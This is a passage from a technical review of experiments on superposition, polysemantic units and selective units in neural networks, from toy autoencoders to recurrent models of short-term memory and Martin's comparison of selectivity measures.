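They first trained autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, with neighbours the most strongly correlated, varying the number of units. With fewer than six units, the network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network did. With six to ten units, it arranged them in opposed pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference. With 12 units, each feature had its own dimension.

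Prieto and colleagues then trained autoencoders to reproduce which words occurred in each passage of a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the collection's 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words. The representations of the months formed a circle that matched how often the months appeared near one another. No two of these representations were at right angles, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" or the band members' surnames when each was the only word in the input, but it recovered more than half of their variance in real passages. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

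This kind of sharing was most visible in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors sharing because keeping only the m main patterns of co-occurrence takes a total squared weight of about m, while storing d features at full strength and filtering out the interference takes about d. A single network can use both methods. In one with 800 units, 522 of the most frequent words passed a test of linear recovery, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when networks use each method. A list of the words in a passage is also far simpler than what a language model represents.

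Sharing therefore does harm only when features are both active together and vary independently, because the network then has to preserve each value separately. Strongly correlated words vary in fewer independent ways than there are words, so a narrow layer's shortage of dimensions is smaller than the number of features suggests.

### When individual units matter

These autoencoders have no activation function in their hidden layer, so they give no evidence about selective units. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to each hidden unit to make the units meaningful. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. They trained 1,000 networks at each setting and examined the best.

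When p was 0.5 or more, every unit responded to a single feature. Between 0.2 and 0.5, three units still did, while the other two shared three features. One of those features activated both units, and the other two activated one each. At 0.12, only one unit still responded to a single feature, and at 0.08 none did. At 0.04 and below, each feature activated a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, enough for every feature to have its own.

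As its designers acknowledge, this network only has to copy its input, so the hidden ReLUs are merely an obstacle. If the hidden units have biases, for example, training makes those biases positive so that the units behave linearly. Elhage and colleagues therefore turned to a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of each feature. Active features in this task take values between −1 and 1. A ReLU unit can pass on only one sign, so without sharing, each feature needs two units, one for positive values and one for negative. The network had 100 features and 40 units.

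| p | Average number of active features | Hidden units after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | All serve one feature each |
| 0.3 | 30 | All serve one feature each |
| 0.1 | 10 | A few are slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | 3 | A few are highly polysemantic and serve unimportant features |
| 0.01 | 1 | More are polysemantic |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | The polysemantic units serve still more features |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | All are highly polysemantic |

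Every row has the same number of features and the same number of units, so having too few units cannot by itself explain the sharing. These networks shared units between features only when few features were active together, and when many were active, the networks formed selective units and left some features out.

Units were thus selective under a heavy load, which is the direction Bowers and colleagues predicted from short-term memory. But these networks could leave features out, whereas a network that has to reproduce every word in a list cannot leave out words. Forty units can compute 20 absolute values without sharing. Each feature was only 80% as important as the one before it, so the remaining 80 features together made up about 1% of the total importance, and dropping them added little to the error.

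At intermediate values of p, many polysemantic units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. An experimenter who looked only at the inputs that activate such a unit most strongly would probably call it selective.

Elhage and colleagues traced how units in one of these networks could share a computation. One unit received feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −1/2, and its outgoing weights were 1/2 to A's output and 2 to B's. When B is −1, the unit's activity is 1/2, which adds the correct value of 1 to B's output and an error of only 1/4 to A's. When A is 1, the activity is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but an error of 4 to B's. Because almost all the interference fell on B's output, a single extra unit could deal with it by suppressing that output whenever the large error would occur. The final ReLU removed any negative result.

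### The dispute over compressed computation

A later experiment seemed to give a larger example of units sharing a computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU units to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Computing 50 of them perfectly and ignoring the rest gives an average squared error of 1/12 per active feature, and the trained network had a lower error. The researchers called this compressed computation. They suspected that it might differ from computing in superposition, because the solutions seemed to depend less than expected on how rare the features were, but they could not determine whether it did.

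The network also had a residual connection, which adds the input to the output without passing it through the units. The correct output was ReLU(x) + x, so the residual connection was meant to supply x and the units ReLU(x). The experimenters had first encoded the 100 features along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Those directions were only nearly at right angles, so the residual connection added a little of each feature to the outputs for the others. The units could lower the loss by cancelling this interference.

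In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) showed that the task is mathematically the same as training a plain network to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leaks. They could therefore change the leaks directly, and when they removed them by setting M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network already trained with leaks lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without them. Larger leaks increased the advantage, up to a point.

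These results are strong evidence that the advantage came from the leaks. How the units used the leaks is less fully explained. Bhagat and colleagues constructed a set of weights from M alone that reproduced the general pattern but had a higher loss than the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs. With dense inputs (p of about 0.2 or more), the networks tended to give half the features one unit each and almost ignore the other half, much like the absolute-value networks under a heavy load.

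Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then asked what would make the network share units on the clean task. Heimersheim was a co-author of both earlier papers. The new network had no residual connection and 100 features, of which an average of two were active at once. It still computed half the features and dropped the rest when trained on squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had a similar effect.

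The exponent in the loss can determine whether a network does better by dropping a feature or by representing both imperfectly. Suppose one code drops a feature, making errors of 1 and 0 on two features, while another makes an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first code and 1.28 for the second, so dropping a feature gives the lower loss. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and about 0.82, so representing both does.

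The network trained on fourth powers used five to seven units for each feature, and each unit served ten to twelve features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by moving the activities that one feature produced onto another feature's units. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output switched to the second feature. They also replaced the trained weights with a simplified version that kept only the assignment of units to features and three adjustable numbers. Its loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 28 times for a network that computed half the features perfectly and dropped the rest. Sharing units does make the network less accurate, since its outputs are systematically too small, which limits how much an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones.

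Rare activity was therefore not enough to make the 50-unit network share units, even with twice as many features as units. The absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues did share units under squared error, but their outputs passed through a bias and a ReLU, which can remove small interference from inactive features. The outputs of the 50-unit network are plain weighted sums, so any interference counts as error. This difference plausibly explains why the two results differ, and it fits the earlier calculation in which two features gained from sharing one unit only when the decoder was nonlinear.

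## Experiments on recurrent networks that hold several words at once

Psychologists use networks that repeat lists of words to model immediate serial recall, a standard test of short-term memory in which a person reads or hears a list and repeats it in order. These networks have to repeat the whole list, so they can't handle a heavy load by leaving out some words, unlike the absolute-value networks, which left out some features.

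### A network that repeats lists

Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Short-term memory for serial order*, modelled this test with a recurrent network, in which the hidden units receive their own previous activities along with each new input. The network had 200 hidden units, an input unit and an output unit for each of the 26 letters, an extra input unit to signal the start of recall, and an extra output unit to signal the end of the list. Letters entered one at a time, and each changed the activities that earlier letters had left. After the last letter, a single pattern over the hidden units had to hold the whole list.

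Most other models of the time stored items and order separately. They represented the letter A in the same way wherever it occurred in a list, and stored the order by temporarily linking letters to positions or by making earlier letters more active. Botvinick and Plaut's network learned combined codes, with one pattern for A in first position and a different one for A in second. To hold the list ABC, it superimposed the patterns for A in first, B in second and C in third position.

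These patterns were distributed, so a blend of them could be ambiguous. According to Bowers and colleagues (2015), Botvinick and Plaut expected the network to learn during training which sequences are common, and to recall the most likely list when a blend fits several. Botvinick and Plaut argued that this bias removes enough of the ambiguity for distributed codes to match human recall. On that account, a network can hold several items without any selective units.

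### New letters and new syllables

Bowers, Damian and Davis (2009), in *A Fundamental Limitation of the Conjunctive Codes Learned in PDP Models*, objected to the combined codes. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is an approach in psychology that models the mind with networks like this one.) A network that stores each letter together with its position, and also learns which letters tend to follow which, depends heavily on the lists it was trained on. People remember a list better when its neighbouring letters often occur together, but the network was too sensitive to this. A modified version did better but still failed in important respects.

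The two sides then turned to items the network had never seen. In the original design each letter had its own input unit, so the network had no obvious way to handle a new letter. Bowers, Damian and Davis therefore represented each letter as a pattern of five active input units and trained the network on lists drawn from a small set of these patterns. It learned to recall familiar letters but usually failed on a new one, even when that was the only letter in the list, so its memory span for new letters was about zero.

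Botvinick and Plaut replied with a network that could recall a new item. Its items were 1,000 syllables, each made of an opening consonant, a vowel and a closing consonant, with ten possibilities for each position. They trained it on 999 of these, in lists of up to three, and it recalled the syllable they had left out. Bowers, Damian and Davis then trained a network on 500 of 600 possible syllables, and it recalled new and familiar syllables about equally well.

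Botvinick and Plaut's *Postscript* (2009) also responded to a point about the brain, that studies reporting neurons that respond to combinations of item and position have often also reported neurons that respond to items regardless of position. But neither side had established what kind of code the successful networks used. The syllable networks could hold new items, but their hidden units might have been distributed or selective.

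### Recall without order

Bowers and colleagues (2014) simplified the task by letting a recurrent network recall the words in any order. They trained it to hold several words at once over the same units, and it developed selective units for letters and for whole words. The number of these selective units rose with the level of superposition. According to the University of Bristol, training the network on one word at a time produced units that each responded to many different words.

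A blend of several words is not always ambiguous, as the linearly independent patterns for coloured shapes showed. *Superposition Catastrophe*, a set of informal study notes on this work, mentions a vocabulary of 30 words and a condition with distributed letter codes in which blends could not be ambiguous and no selective responses appeared. If the notes are accurate, holding several words at once was not enough to produce selective units, and their blends also had to be potentially ambiguous. That would support the theory more directly than an effect of the number of words alone, but the notes are brief and secondhand.

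These networks were not tested on new words, so one objection remains. Theorists usually attribute generalisation to distributed codes, because a new item's pattern overlaps with those of similar familiar items. If short-term memory needs selective units and generalisation needs distributed codes, it is hard to see how a person can read and repeat a short list of invented words such as "blap, dram, samp".

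### Single words and lists compared

Bowers and colleagues (2015) addressed this objection by returning to serial recall and varying list length and vocabulary separately. Their network had 200 hidden units and 30 speech sounds. Each word combined one of ten opening sounds, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing sounds, allowing 1,000 possible words. The input and output layers had one unit per sound, and each word activated three of them. The three most active output units counted as the network's answer.

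The training vocabulary was a random selection of 30 or 300 words in which individual sounds, and pairs of sounds, occurred at similar rates. Some networks trained on one word at a time, and others trained on lists whose length rose from one word to nine and then started again at one. The list networks trained until they could recall half of all lists of six familiar words, which is roughly human performance.

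| Training | Vocabulary | Training trials | Units with a selectivity score above 0.5 | Recall of new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 words | Up to 1 million | 0 | 81% |
| One word at a time | 300 words | Up to 1 million | 0 | 100% |
| Lists of one to nine | 30 words | 3 million | 0 | Very poor |
| Lists of one to nine | 300 words | 15 million | 12.4 on average | Close to recall of familiar words |

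Selective units appeared only in networks trained on lists from the large vocabulary. Bowers and colleagues repeated the whole experiment five times, which gave the average of 12.4 (standard deviation 2.6).

The network that trained on 30 single words recalled 59% of new words as soon as it had mastered the familiar ones, and 81% after further training, so 30 words can be enough for a network to learn how sounds combine. The list network had the same 30 words but failed almost completely on new ones. Much of its failure must therefore come from having to hold several words at once.

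Both single-word networks recalled new words without selective units, so generalisation alone does not require them. The claim applies only to networks that hold several items.

### How the selectivity score works

To find selective units, Bowers and colleagues gave each trained network all 1,000 words, one at a time, and recorded the activity of every hidden unit. A unit's score for a sound is the smallest gap in activity between any word that contains the sound and any word that does not. For example, if the unit's lowest activity for words with a K is 0.8 and its highest for other words is 0.2, its score for K is 0.6. The maximum score of 1 requires an activity of 1 for every word with the sound and 0 for every other word.

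A score is negative if the unit is less active for every word with the sound than for any word without it, which means that low activity indicates the sound.

This is a strict measure. If a single word without a K raised the example unit's activation to 0.75, the unit's score would fall from 0.6 to 0.05, even if its responses to the other 999 words stayed the same. A network with no units above 0.5 may still contain units with a strong preference for one sound. The experimenters also plotted the responses of every unit and saw no pattern in the three networks without selective units, although a weaker preference can be harder to see in such a plot than clean separation. Martin later used other measures of selectivity.

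In the network that trained on lists from 300 words, many plots had clear bands. One hidden unit had a band of responses near 1 and another near 0, and the upper band contained exactly the words with a K. In the run that Bowers and colleagues examined in detail, 14 units reached a score of 0.5, each for a different sound. With a threshold of 0.1, 33 units were selective, four of them with negative scores. These 33 units covered all ten vowels but only five of the ten opening consonants and seven of the ten closing ones.

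Even in this network, most of the hidden layer was not selective. On average, 12.4 units (about 6% of the layer) had a selectivity above 0.5, and 23.8 (about 12%) had a selectivity above 0.1. A typical word drove 28 hidden units (14%) above an activity of 0.5. Each of the 14 strongly selective units responds to a tenth of all words, so an average word activates between one and two of them. By this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, more than 90% of the units active for a typical word were not strongly selective.

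Sparseness changed less than selectivity did. In the network trained on lists from 30 words, a typical word activated 20% of the hidden units, compared with 14% in the network trained on the large vocabulary. Bowers and colleagues attribute the small drop to the selective units, which are inactive for most words. They conclude that selectivity, rather than sparseness, accompanied success with new words.

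### Removing single units

A unit can be selective without affecting what the network does. To test whether the selective units mattered, Bowers and colleagues removed each of the 33 units in turn and checked the network's recall of all 1,000 words, again testing one word at a time. If a unit with a positive score is necessary for a sound, removing it should impair recall of words with that sound but not of other words.

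The rest did stay intact. Recall of words without the relevant sound remained at 99% or 100% after every removal of a positive unit. Words that contained the sound suffered more, with an average failure rate of 25%, but the effect varied enormously. Some examples illustrate the range:

| Sound | Selectivity score | Failures on words with the sound after removal |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.42 | 100% |
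| f | 0.36 | 81% |
| r | 0.64 | 45% |
| k | 0.73 | 33% |
| x | 0.86 | 0% |
| i | 0.99 | 0% |

Redundancy explains some of the failures to find an effect. The network had two positive units for "i", so either could have compensated for the loss of the other. However, removing the more selective one did nothing, while removing the less selective one was disastrous. Redundant units cannot explain the result for "x", which had only one selective unit, so Bowers and colleagues infer that the network also had some kind of distributed code for that sound.

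A higher score did not make a unit more important. Averaging the published figures gives a failure rate of about 16% after removing any one of the 14 units with scores of at least 0.5, and 33% for the 15 positive units with lower scores. The removals confirm that the damage from losing a selective unit is specific to its sound, but they do not support the stronger idea that the most selective units hold most of the network's memory.

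Removing two of the four units with negative scores had a very different effect. When Bowers and colleagues removed the negative unit for "o", the network failed on every word without an "o". When they removed one of the negative units for "v", it failed on 97% of the words without a "v". They call these "anything-but" units and suggest treating them as parts of a distributed code, since the units do not seem to represent one specific sound.

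Bowers and colleagues did not remove nonselective units for comparison, so this test cannot show whether selective units matter more. They also tested recall of single words, while their theory is about why a network needs selective units to hold several at once. Removing selective units and then testing recall of six-word lists would test the theory more directly.

### Why a larger vocabulary could matter

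Bowers and colleagues extend Botvinick and Plaut's idea to explain the difference between the two list networks. With a small vocabulary, a network can resolve most blends by favoring familiar words. Bowers and colleagues call this a lexical bias. It works well for familiar words but badly for new ones, which the network tends to replace with familiar words that fit the blend.

Suppose a network has been trained on the words BAN and CEP but not on BEP or CAN. If the hidden layer records only which sounds are present, BAN with CEP produces the same blend as BEP with CAN. A bias toward familiar words then makes the network output BAN and CEP for both pairs, which is right for the first pair but wrong for the second.

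This strategy quickly becomes less reliable as the vocabulary grows, according to a simple count that Bowers and colleagues do not make. The sounds in BAN and CEP can form three other pairs of words: BAP and CEN, BEN and CAP, and BEP and CAN. The lexical bias fails to rule out a pair only if both its words are in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary is 30 words chosen at random from 1,000, the chance of that is less than one in a thousand for each pair. With 300 words, it is about 9%.

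The next table extends the count to longer lists. It gives the average number of other sets of familiar words with exactly the same sounds, assuming a random vocabulary and a list with no repeated sounds.

| Words in the list | Vocabulary of 30 words | Vocabulary of 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.03 | About 510 |

With the small vocabulary, knowing the sounds and the vocabulary is nearly always enough to identify the words, even in a list of six. With the large vocabulary, it usually isn't enough for lists of three or more words. According to Bowers and colleagues, the network must then learn selective units instead of fully distributed codes. As a side effect, it recalls new words well, because it no longer relies on a lexical bias that could turn them into familiar ones.

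The explanation fits both the poor recall of new words after training on lists drawn from 30 words and the much better recall after training on the same words one at a time. But this evidence is indirect. If the lexical bias is real, most wrong answers to new words should be familiar words, and Bowers and colleagues do not report what the wrong answers were.

Bowers and colleagues accept that someone may yet find a network that holds several familiar and new items at once with distributed codes. Some models of serial recall store the list in temporary changes to connection weights and activate only one item at a time, so the items never blend. A network might also alternate rapidly between the patterns for JOHN and PAUL. Bowers and colleagues regard both approaches as ways of avoiding the superposition catastrophe rather than solving it.

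### Units for sounds do not identify words

The network's selective units responded to sounds rather than words. A selective code for words would remove the ambiguity in the table above, but units for sounds, like the separate units for colours and shapes, leave all the alternatives in the table open. The argument that selective codes are unambiguous therefore holds here for the sounds but not for the words that contain them.

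Repeated vowels cause a further problem. A list of six words contains on average fewer than five different vowels, because there are only ten to choose from. A unit that only detects whether a vowel is present cannot be used to tell which words share it.

The 300-word network nevertheless recalled lists in order, so its hidden layer must have held information about which sounds belonged to which position. The selectivity test could not detect it, because the experimenters presented the words one at a time. A unit that responds to K only in the first word of a list would get the same score as a unit that responds to K anywhere. To store the order, the network might have used units for combinations of sound and position, graded levels of activity, or the many nonselective units.

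Selective units may therefore be compatible with Botvinick and Plaut's combined codes. A unit that responds to "K in first position" would be selective in one sense, but its response would also depend on position, as in the combined codes. Bowers and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. Testing it would require recording each unit while the same word appeared at different positions in a list.

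Units for sounds could still help. If each sound has its own unit, or its own set of units for different positions, sounds do not interfere with one another, and the network only has to keep track of positions. New words cause no special difficulty because they consist of familiar sounds. This is a plausible reason for the good recall of new words, but it applies to units for sounds, not units for whole words.

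### Earlier networks under the same test

If selective units support recall of new items, they should appear in earlier networks that could recall new items and be absent from those that could not. Bowers and colleagues rebuilt three networks from the 2009 exchange to test this.

| Rebuilt network | Training vocabulary | Longest list | Units above 0.5 | Recall of new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
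| Bowers, Damian and Davis, letters | 25 letters | 9 | 0 | Near zero |
| Bowers, Damian and Davis, syllables | 500 of 600 syllables | 9 | 12 of 200 | Similar to familiar items |
| Botvinick and Plaut, syllables | 999 of 1,000 syllables | 3 | 18 of 75 | Successful |

Botvinick and Plaut's original 2006 network, which used a vocabulary of letters, also had no units above 0.5. The prediction was therefore correct for every network, although they differed in width, training and maximum list length. The selectivity account deserves credit for working on networks that other researchers, or the same researchers for another purpose, had designed.

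But the letter network and the syllable networks differ in more than vocabulary size. The letters were random patterns of five input units, so a new letter was an arbitrary new pattern, whereas a new syllable was a new combination of three sounds that the network had already practised. This may partly explain the difference in recall. It may also partly explain the difference in selectivity, because the syllable networks already had one input unit and one output unit for every sound.

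A hidden unit can easily become selective by passing one sound from its input unit to its output unit. This may explain why the selective units coded sounds, but it cannot fully explain why they appeared, because the single-word networks and the 30-word list network of 2015 had the same input and output units and developed no selective hidden units.

### Which quantity produced the selective units

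The selective units in the 2015 experiment coded sounds, and the hidden layer had more than six units for every sound, so the network had enough width. The result is therefore evidence about load and vocabulary, but the experiment does not test what happens when features outnumber units.

Networks with a vocabulary of 300 words developed selective units when they trained on lists, but not when they trained on single words. Networks that trained on lists from a vocabulary of 30 words developed none, so holding several words at once was necessary for selective units but not sufficient. The comparison covers only two training schedules, one word at a time and a mixture of list lengths from one to nine, so it cannot show how the number of selective units changes with each additional word.

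The syllable networks suggest that units can become selective without long lists. Botvinick and Plaut's network never held more than three syllables, yet 24% of its hidden units scored above 0.5 for selectivity, compared with 6% in the syllable network trained on lists of up to nine. The two networks also differed in vocabulary and width, so the higher percentage does not show that a lower load favours selectivity.

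Vocabulary size may be a proxy for the share of possible words that a network knows. Thirty words are 3% of the 1,000 possible words, and 300 are 30%. The counts of confusable lists depend on this share, because a lexical bias can rule out fewer combinations when the network knows more of the possible words. A vocabulary of 27 words made from nine sounds, three for each place in the word, would be small but contain every possible combination, so a lexical bias could not rule any out.

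This could help reconcile two papers by Bowers and colleagues. In 2014 they found selective units in a network that, according to the study notes, had a vocabulary of only 30 words. In 2015 they found none in their list network, which also had 30 words. If the 2014 words recombined the same letters more often, their blends would have been more ambiguous even with the same number of words. The requirement to recall words in order might also explain the difference, since patterns that depend on position are easier to separate. Varying the share of possible words included in the vocabulary, while keeping the vocabulary size constant, would help decide between these explanations.

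A larger vocabulary also makes sounds more independent. With 30 words, each combination of an opening consonant and a vowel occurs in fewer than one word on average, so a network can treat each word as a single item. With 300 words, each combination occurs in about three, and the network has to distinguish words that differ only in their final sound, which makes it more useful to represent sounds separately. But the single-word network with 300 words developed no selective units, so independence between sounds could contribute only in combination with load.

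Training length is harder to rule out. The list network with 300 words trained for 15 million trials, five times as many as the list network with 30 words and at least 15 times as many as the single-word networks. Units might become selective slowly in all of these networks, with only the longest run giving them enough time. Bowers and colleagues addressed this possibility by pointing to other single-word networks with narrower hidden layers, one of which trained for 10 million trials without developing units above 0.5.

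That control makes it unlikely that training length alone explains the difference, but it used single words, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the list network with a 30-word vocabulary had continued from 3 million trials to 15 million. Lists had five words on average, so each of the 30 words occurred about 500,000 times in training and each of the 300 words about 250,000 times. The network with selective units therefore had more training overall but less practice with each word.

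## Later tests with other networks and other measures of selectivity

Nicholas Martin, who completed a doctorate at the University of Bristol in 2021, repeated the free-recall experiment of Bowers and colleagues (2014) with newer software. His networks recalled lists about as well as the original networks did, but the networks that had to hold more words at once did not develop more selective units.

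### Repeating the free-recall experiment

The networks received a list of words one at a time and then had to activate the output unit for each word, in any order. The three-letter words were built like those in the 2015 experiment, and the hidden layer again had 200 units.

Bowers and colleagues had made ambiguous blends more likely by using longer lists, a larger vocabulary, and input patterns that overlap even when two words share no letters. Martin varied list length and vocabulary size. He trained separate networks on lists of one, three, five or seven words from a vocabulary of 30 or 300, and ran each of the eight combinations five times. He used the overlapping inputs throughout because they had produced the most selective units in 2014.

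The effect he was looking for was large in the 2014 networks. With a vocabulary of 300 words, they had no letter-selective units after training on single words, an average of six after lists of three words, and 28 after lists of five or seven. With a vocabulary of 30 words, their selective units responded to whole words instead of letters.

Martin could not train networks with all the original settings. Bowers and colleagues had used an older program with its own training algorithm, started every list with the hidden units at an activity of 0.5, and drawn the starting weights from a wide range, −1 to 1. In Martin's software, networks with the original algorithm or the 0.5 starting activity failed to learn the hardest lists. He therefore ran three versions that did learn:

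- The first had small starting weights and adjusted them after every 32 lists.
- The second was closer to the original, with starting weights between −1 and 1 and an adjustment after every list.
- The third used long short-term memory units (LSTMs), which have gates that control what each unit stores, passes on and forgets.

| Network | Seven-word lists recalled perfectly (300-word vocabulary) | Highest score for a word | Highest score for a letter |
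|---|---|---|---|
| Small starting weights | 29% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Large starting weights | 36% | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 98% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The original network had recalled about 20% of the seven-word lists. The selectivity scores in the table are based on the smallest gap in activity, as in 2014. None of the 120 trained networks had a unit above the original threshold of 0.5, so Martin also counted units that scored at least 0.1 for a word or above zero for a letter. Even then, list length had no significant effect in any version. Vocabulary size had a strong effect, but for letters it was the opposite of the effect found in 2014. Networks with a 30-word vocabulary averaged between 21 and 30 letter-selective units, while those with 300 words averaged about one at most.

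The LSTMs are the best evidence that a network can do this task without selective units. A vocabulary of 300 words contains about 40 trillion different sets of seven, and an LSTM saw at most 32 million lists during training, so it cannot have memorised the answers. It recalled nearly all the test lists, although no unit separated a word from the others by as much as 0.1, and none separated a letter from the others at all. However, Martin scored only the units' outputs, so the internal stores behind the gates might still respond selectively.

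Martin also scored each unit at every position in a list, whereas Bowers and colleagues had tested one word at a time. In the first version, networks trained on seven-word lists from the small vocabulary averaged about 22 word-selective units per position, but fewer than six responded to the same word at every position. A unit that looks like a detector for a word presented alone may therefore respond differently later in a list. But each word occurred only once at each position in the test lists, so some of the responses at later positions may reflect the preceding words.

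### Selective units before any training

Martin then scored 72 untrained networks with random weights. One unit had a word score of 0.498, higher than that of any unit in his trained networks. The next table compares untrained networks with trained networks of the second version, which started from the same range of weights. It gives the average number of units, out of 200, with a word score of at least 0.1.

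| Words in each list | 30 words, trained | 30 words, untrained | 300 words, trained | 300 words, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 35.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 41.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 37.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 44.9 | 40.4 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

With 30 words, random weights alone produced almost as many selective units as training did. A unit is selective for a word if its response to that word is well above or below its responses to all the others. With 300 words, the responses fall closer together within the same range, so fewer units are selective by chance.

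Letter-selective units were also common before training. In the small vocabulary, each letter occurs in three words, so a unit counts as selective for a letter if those three words produce its three highest or three lowest responses. Martin calculated that a random ordering of the words would do this for a given letter about once in 2,000 units. With 30 letters, chance would produce about three selective units per network, but the untrained networks had between 22 and 29. The input code probably accounts for most of the excess. Words that share a letter activate the same three input units for it, so even a unit with random weights tends to respond similarly to them.

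An experimenter who uses such low thresholds should therefore subtract the count for untrained networks. In the table, this leaves at most six units for the small vocabulary. In the large vocabulary, only the seven-word lists stand out, with 8.0 units after training and 2.1 before. The first version shows a similar difference, 2.9 against 0.3. Seven-word lists from the large vocabulary are the hardest condition, where the theory of Bowers and colleagues predicts the strongest pressure toward selectivity. Martin's test for an effect of list length seems to have pooled the two vocabularies, so it could easily have missed a rise this small.

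The scoring may have caused the rise, though. Martin scored trained networks only on items they recalled correctly, and these networks recalled only about a third of the lists. Large gaps are more likely when there are fewer words to compare. The LSTMs recalled nearly every list and showed no rise.

The average of 28 letter-selective units above the 0.5 threshold in the 2014 result must have come from training rather than from the random starting weights. No untrained unit passed that threshold, and with 300 words the highest letter score before training was about 0.01.

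### Four scores for the same unit

The memory experiments used only the minimum-gap score. Martin compared it with three other measures in networks that classified images or flowers. Suppose a researcher shows a unit 100 images, ten of them of cats, and wants to know how selective the unit is for cats:

- **Minimum gap** is the lowest response to a cat minus the highest response to any other image. Martin's version replaces negative results with zero.
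- **Precision** is the share of cats among the most active images. Here that means the ten most active, or all the active ones if there are fewer than ten.
- **Class-conditional mean activity** is the average response to cats minus the average response to other images, divided by the sum of the two averages.
- **Maximum informedness** tries every possible threshold. For each one, it adds the share of cats above the threshold to the share of other images below it and subtracts 1. The best result is the score.

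Suppose unit A responds at 0.8 to three of the cats, at 0.2 to one dog, and not at all to the other 96 images. Its scores range from 0 to 0.98, depending on the measure. The measures disagree in other ways on two more invented units. Unit B responds at 0.9 to every cat, at 0.95 to one dog, and at 0.1 to everything else. Unit C responds at 0.51 to every cat and at 0.50 to everything else.

| Measure | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
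|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Class-conditional mean activity | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1 |

Unit A misses seven of the ten cats, but its mean-activity score is nearly perfect because it hardly responds to anything else. Unit B detects cats well, but its response to a single dog reduces its minimum-gap score to zero, the same score as a unit that doesn't respond to cats at all. This is a floor effect, meaning that the measure can't distinguish between units below a certain level. Precision and maximum informedness have the opposite problem, a ceiling effect, because they give unit C a perfect score although its response barely changes.

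Martin found similar disagreements between measures among 9,547 units from 78 trained networks. The minimum-gap score was zero for 70% of the units. On average, networks that classified handwritten digits were more selective than networks that classified irises when measured by mean activity (0.81 against 0.76), but far less selective when measured by maximum informedness (0.68 against 0.96). Martin considers maximum informedness the most reliable of the four measures. An earlier study found no effect of class structure on selectivity, which he attributes to its use of the minimum gap.

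The same floor may have hidden an effect in his memory experiments. At a threshold of 0.5, every count was zero, so the counts could not show any effect of list length. At the lower thresholds, the counts largely reflected the starting weights. If longer lists made many units somewhat more selective without completely separating any letter from the rest, neither count would show it. Scoring the same networks by maximum informedness and comparing them with untrained ones would be a more sensitive test.

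### Explaining the conflict with the earlier results

The choice of measure cannot explain why Bowers and colleagues found highly selective units and Martin did not, because both used the minimum gap and a threshold of 0.5. The activation function cannot explain it either, since Martin's first two versions used the same S-shaped function as the 2014 networks. But among his single-layer classification networks, those with ReLU units were more selective than those with S-shaped units by all four measures.

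The task was also essentially the same as in 2014, and the hardest lists were about equally difficult for the networks. The task could still help explain the difference from the 2015 experiment. In that experiment, the networks recalled words in order, trained on lists of different lengths, and had an output unit for each sound instead of each word. Martin did not test whether any of these differences matters.

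Training is the remaining candidate explanation for the 2014 result. Large starting weights raised the highest scores but did not make selectivity increase with list length, so they do not explain the result on their own. The original training algorithm, the starting activity of 0.5 and unidentified details of the old program remain possible causes. Martin's data do not distinguish between these possibilities because his networks did not learn with those settings. Rerunning the original program and changing one setting at a time could identify the cause.

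For now, the most cautious reading is that load can produce selective units under some training procedures but not in general. Martin's experiments show that networks can hold several words at once without units that meet the selectivity standard used in 2014, but they do not show that the 2014 result was wrong.

### The class a unit prefers and the class that needs it

Martin also tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts how removing it affects the network. He trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, to sort photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. It had 704 units, counting each filter as one, and classified 76% of the test images correctly.

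He removed each unit in turn and noted which class lost the largest share of its correct answers. This class matched the one the unit was most selective for in only 17% to 20% of cases, depending on the selectivity measure. When he instead noted the class that accounted for the largest part of the total loss, the two matched in 28% to 31% of cases. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so selectivity carries some information about which class is affected most. But in a test sample of the units, always naming the class that was most often the worst affected was right 48% of the time by the first criterion and 26% by the second.

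The unit with the highest maximum informedness, 0.72 for cars, made no noticeable difference when Martin removed it. Removing another unit made the network miss 77% of the deer it had previously recognised, although that unit was most selective for horses by precision, mean activity and maximum informedness. Only 36 units, about 5%, mattered mainly to one class. Removing one of them eliminated more than 5% of that class's correct answers, and the class accounted for more than half of all the correct answers lost. On average, these specialised units were less selective than the other units.

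This result comes from a single small network, and removing one unit at a time can miss the importance of units whose role others can fill. Still, it is weaker than the result from the 2015 memory network, where a positive score predicted which words would be harmed, though not how badly. In the image network, the score seldom predicted even which class would be harmed. This may be because the memory units separated their sounds completely, while most of the image units had only a moderate preference.

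### Patterns that a network learned separately

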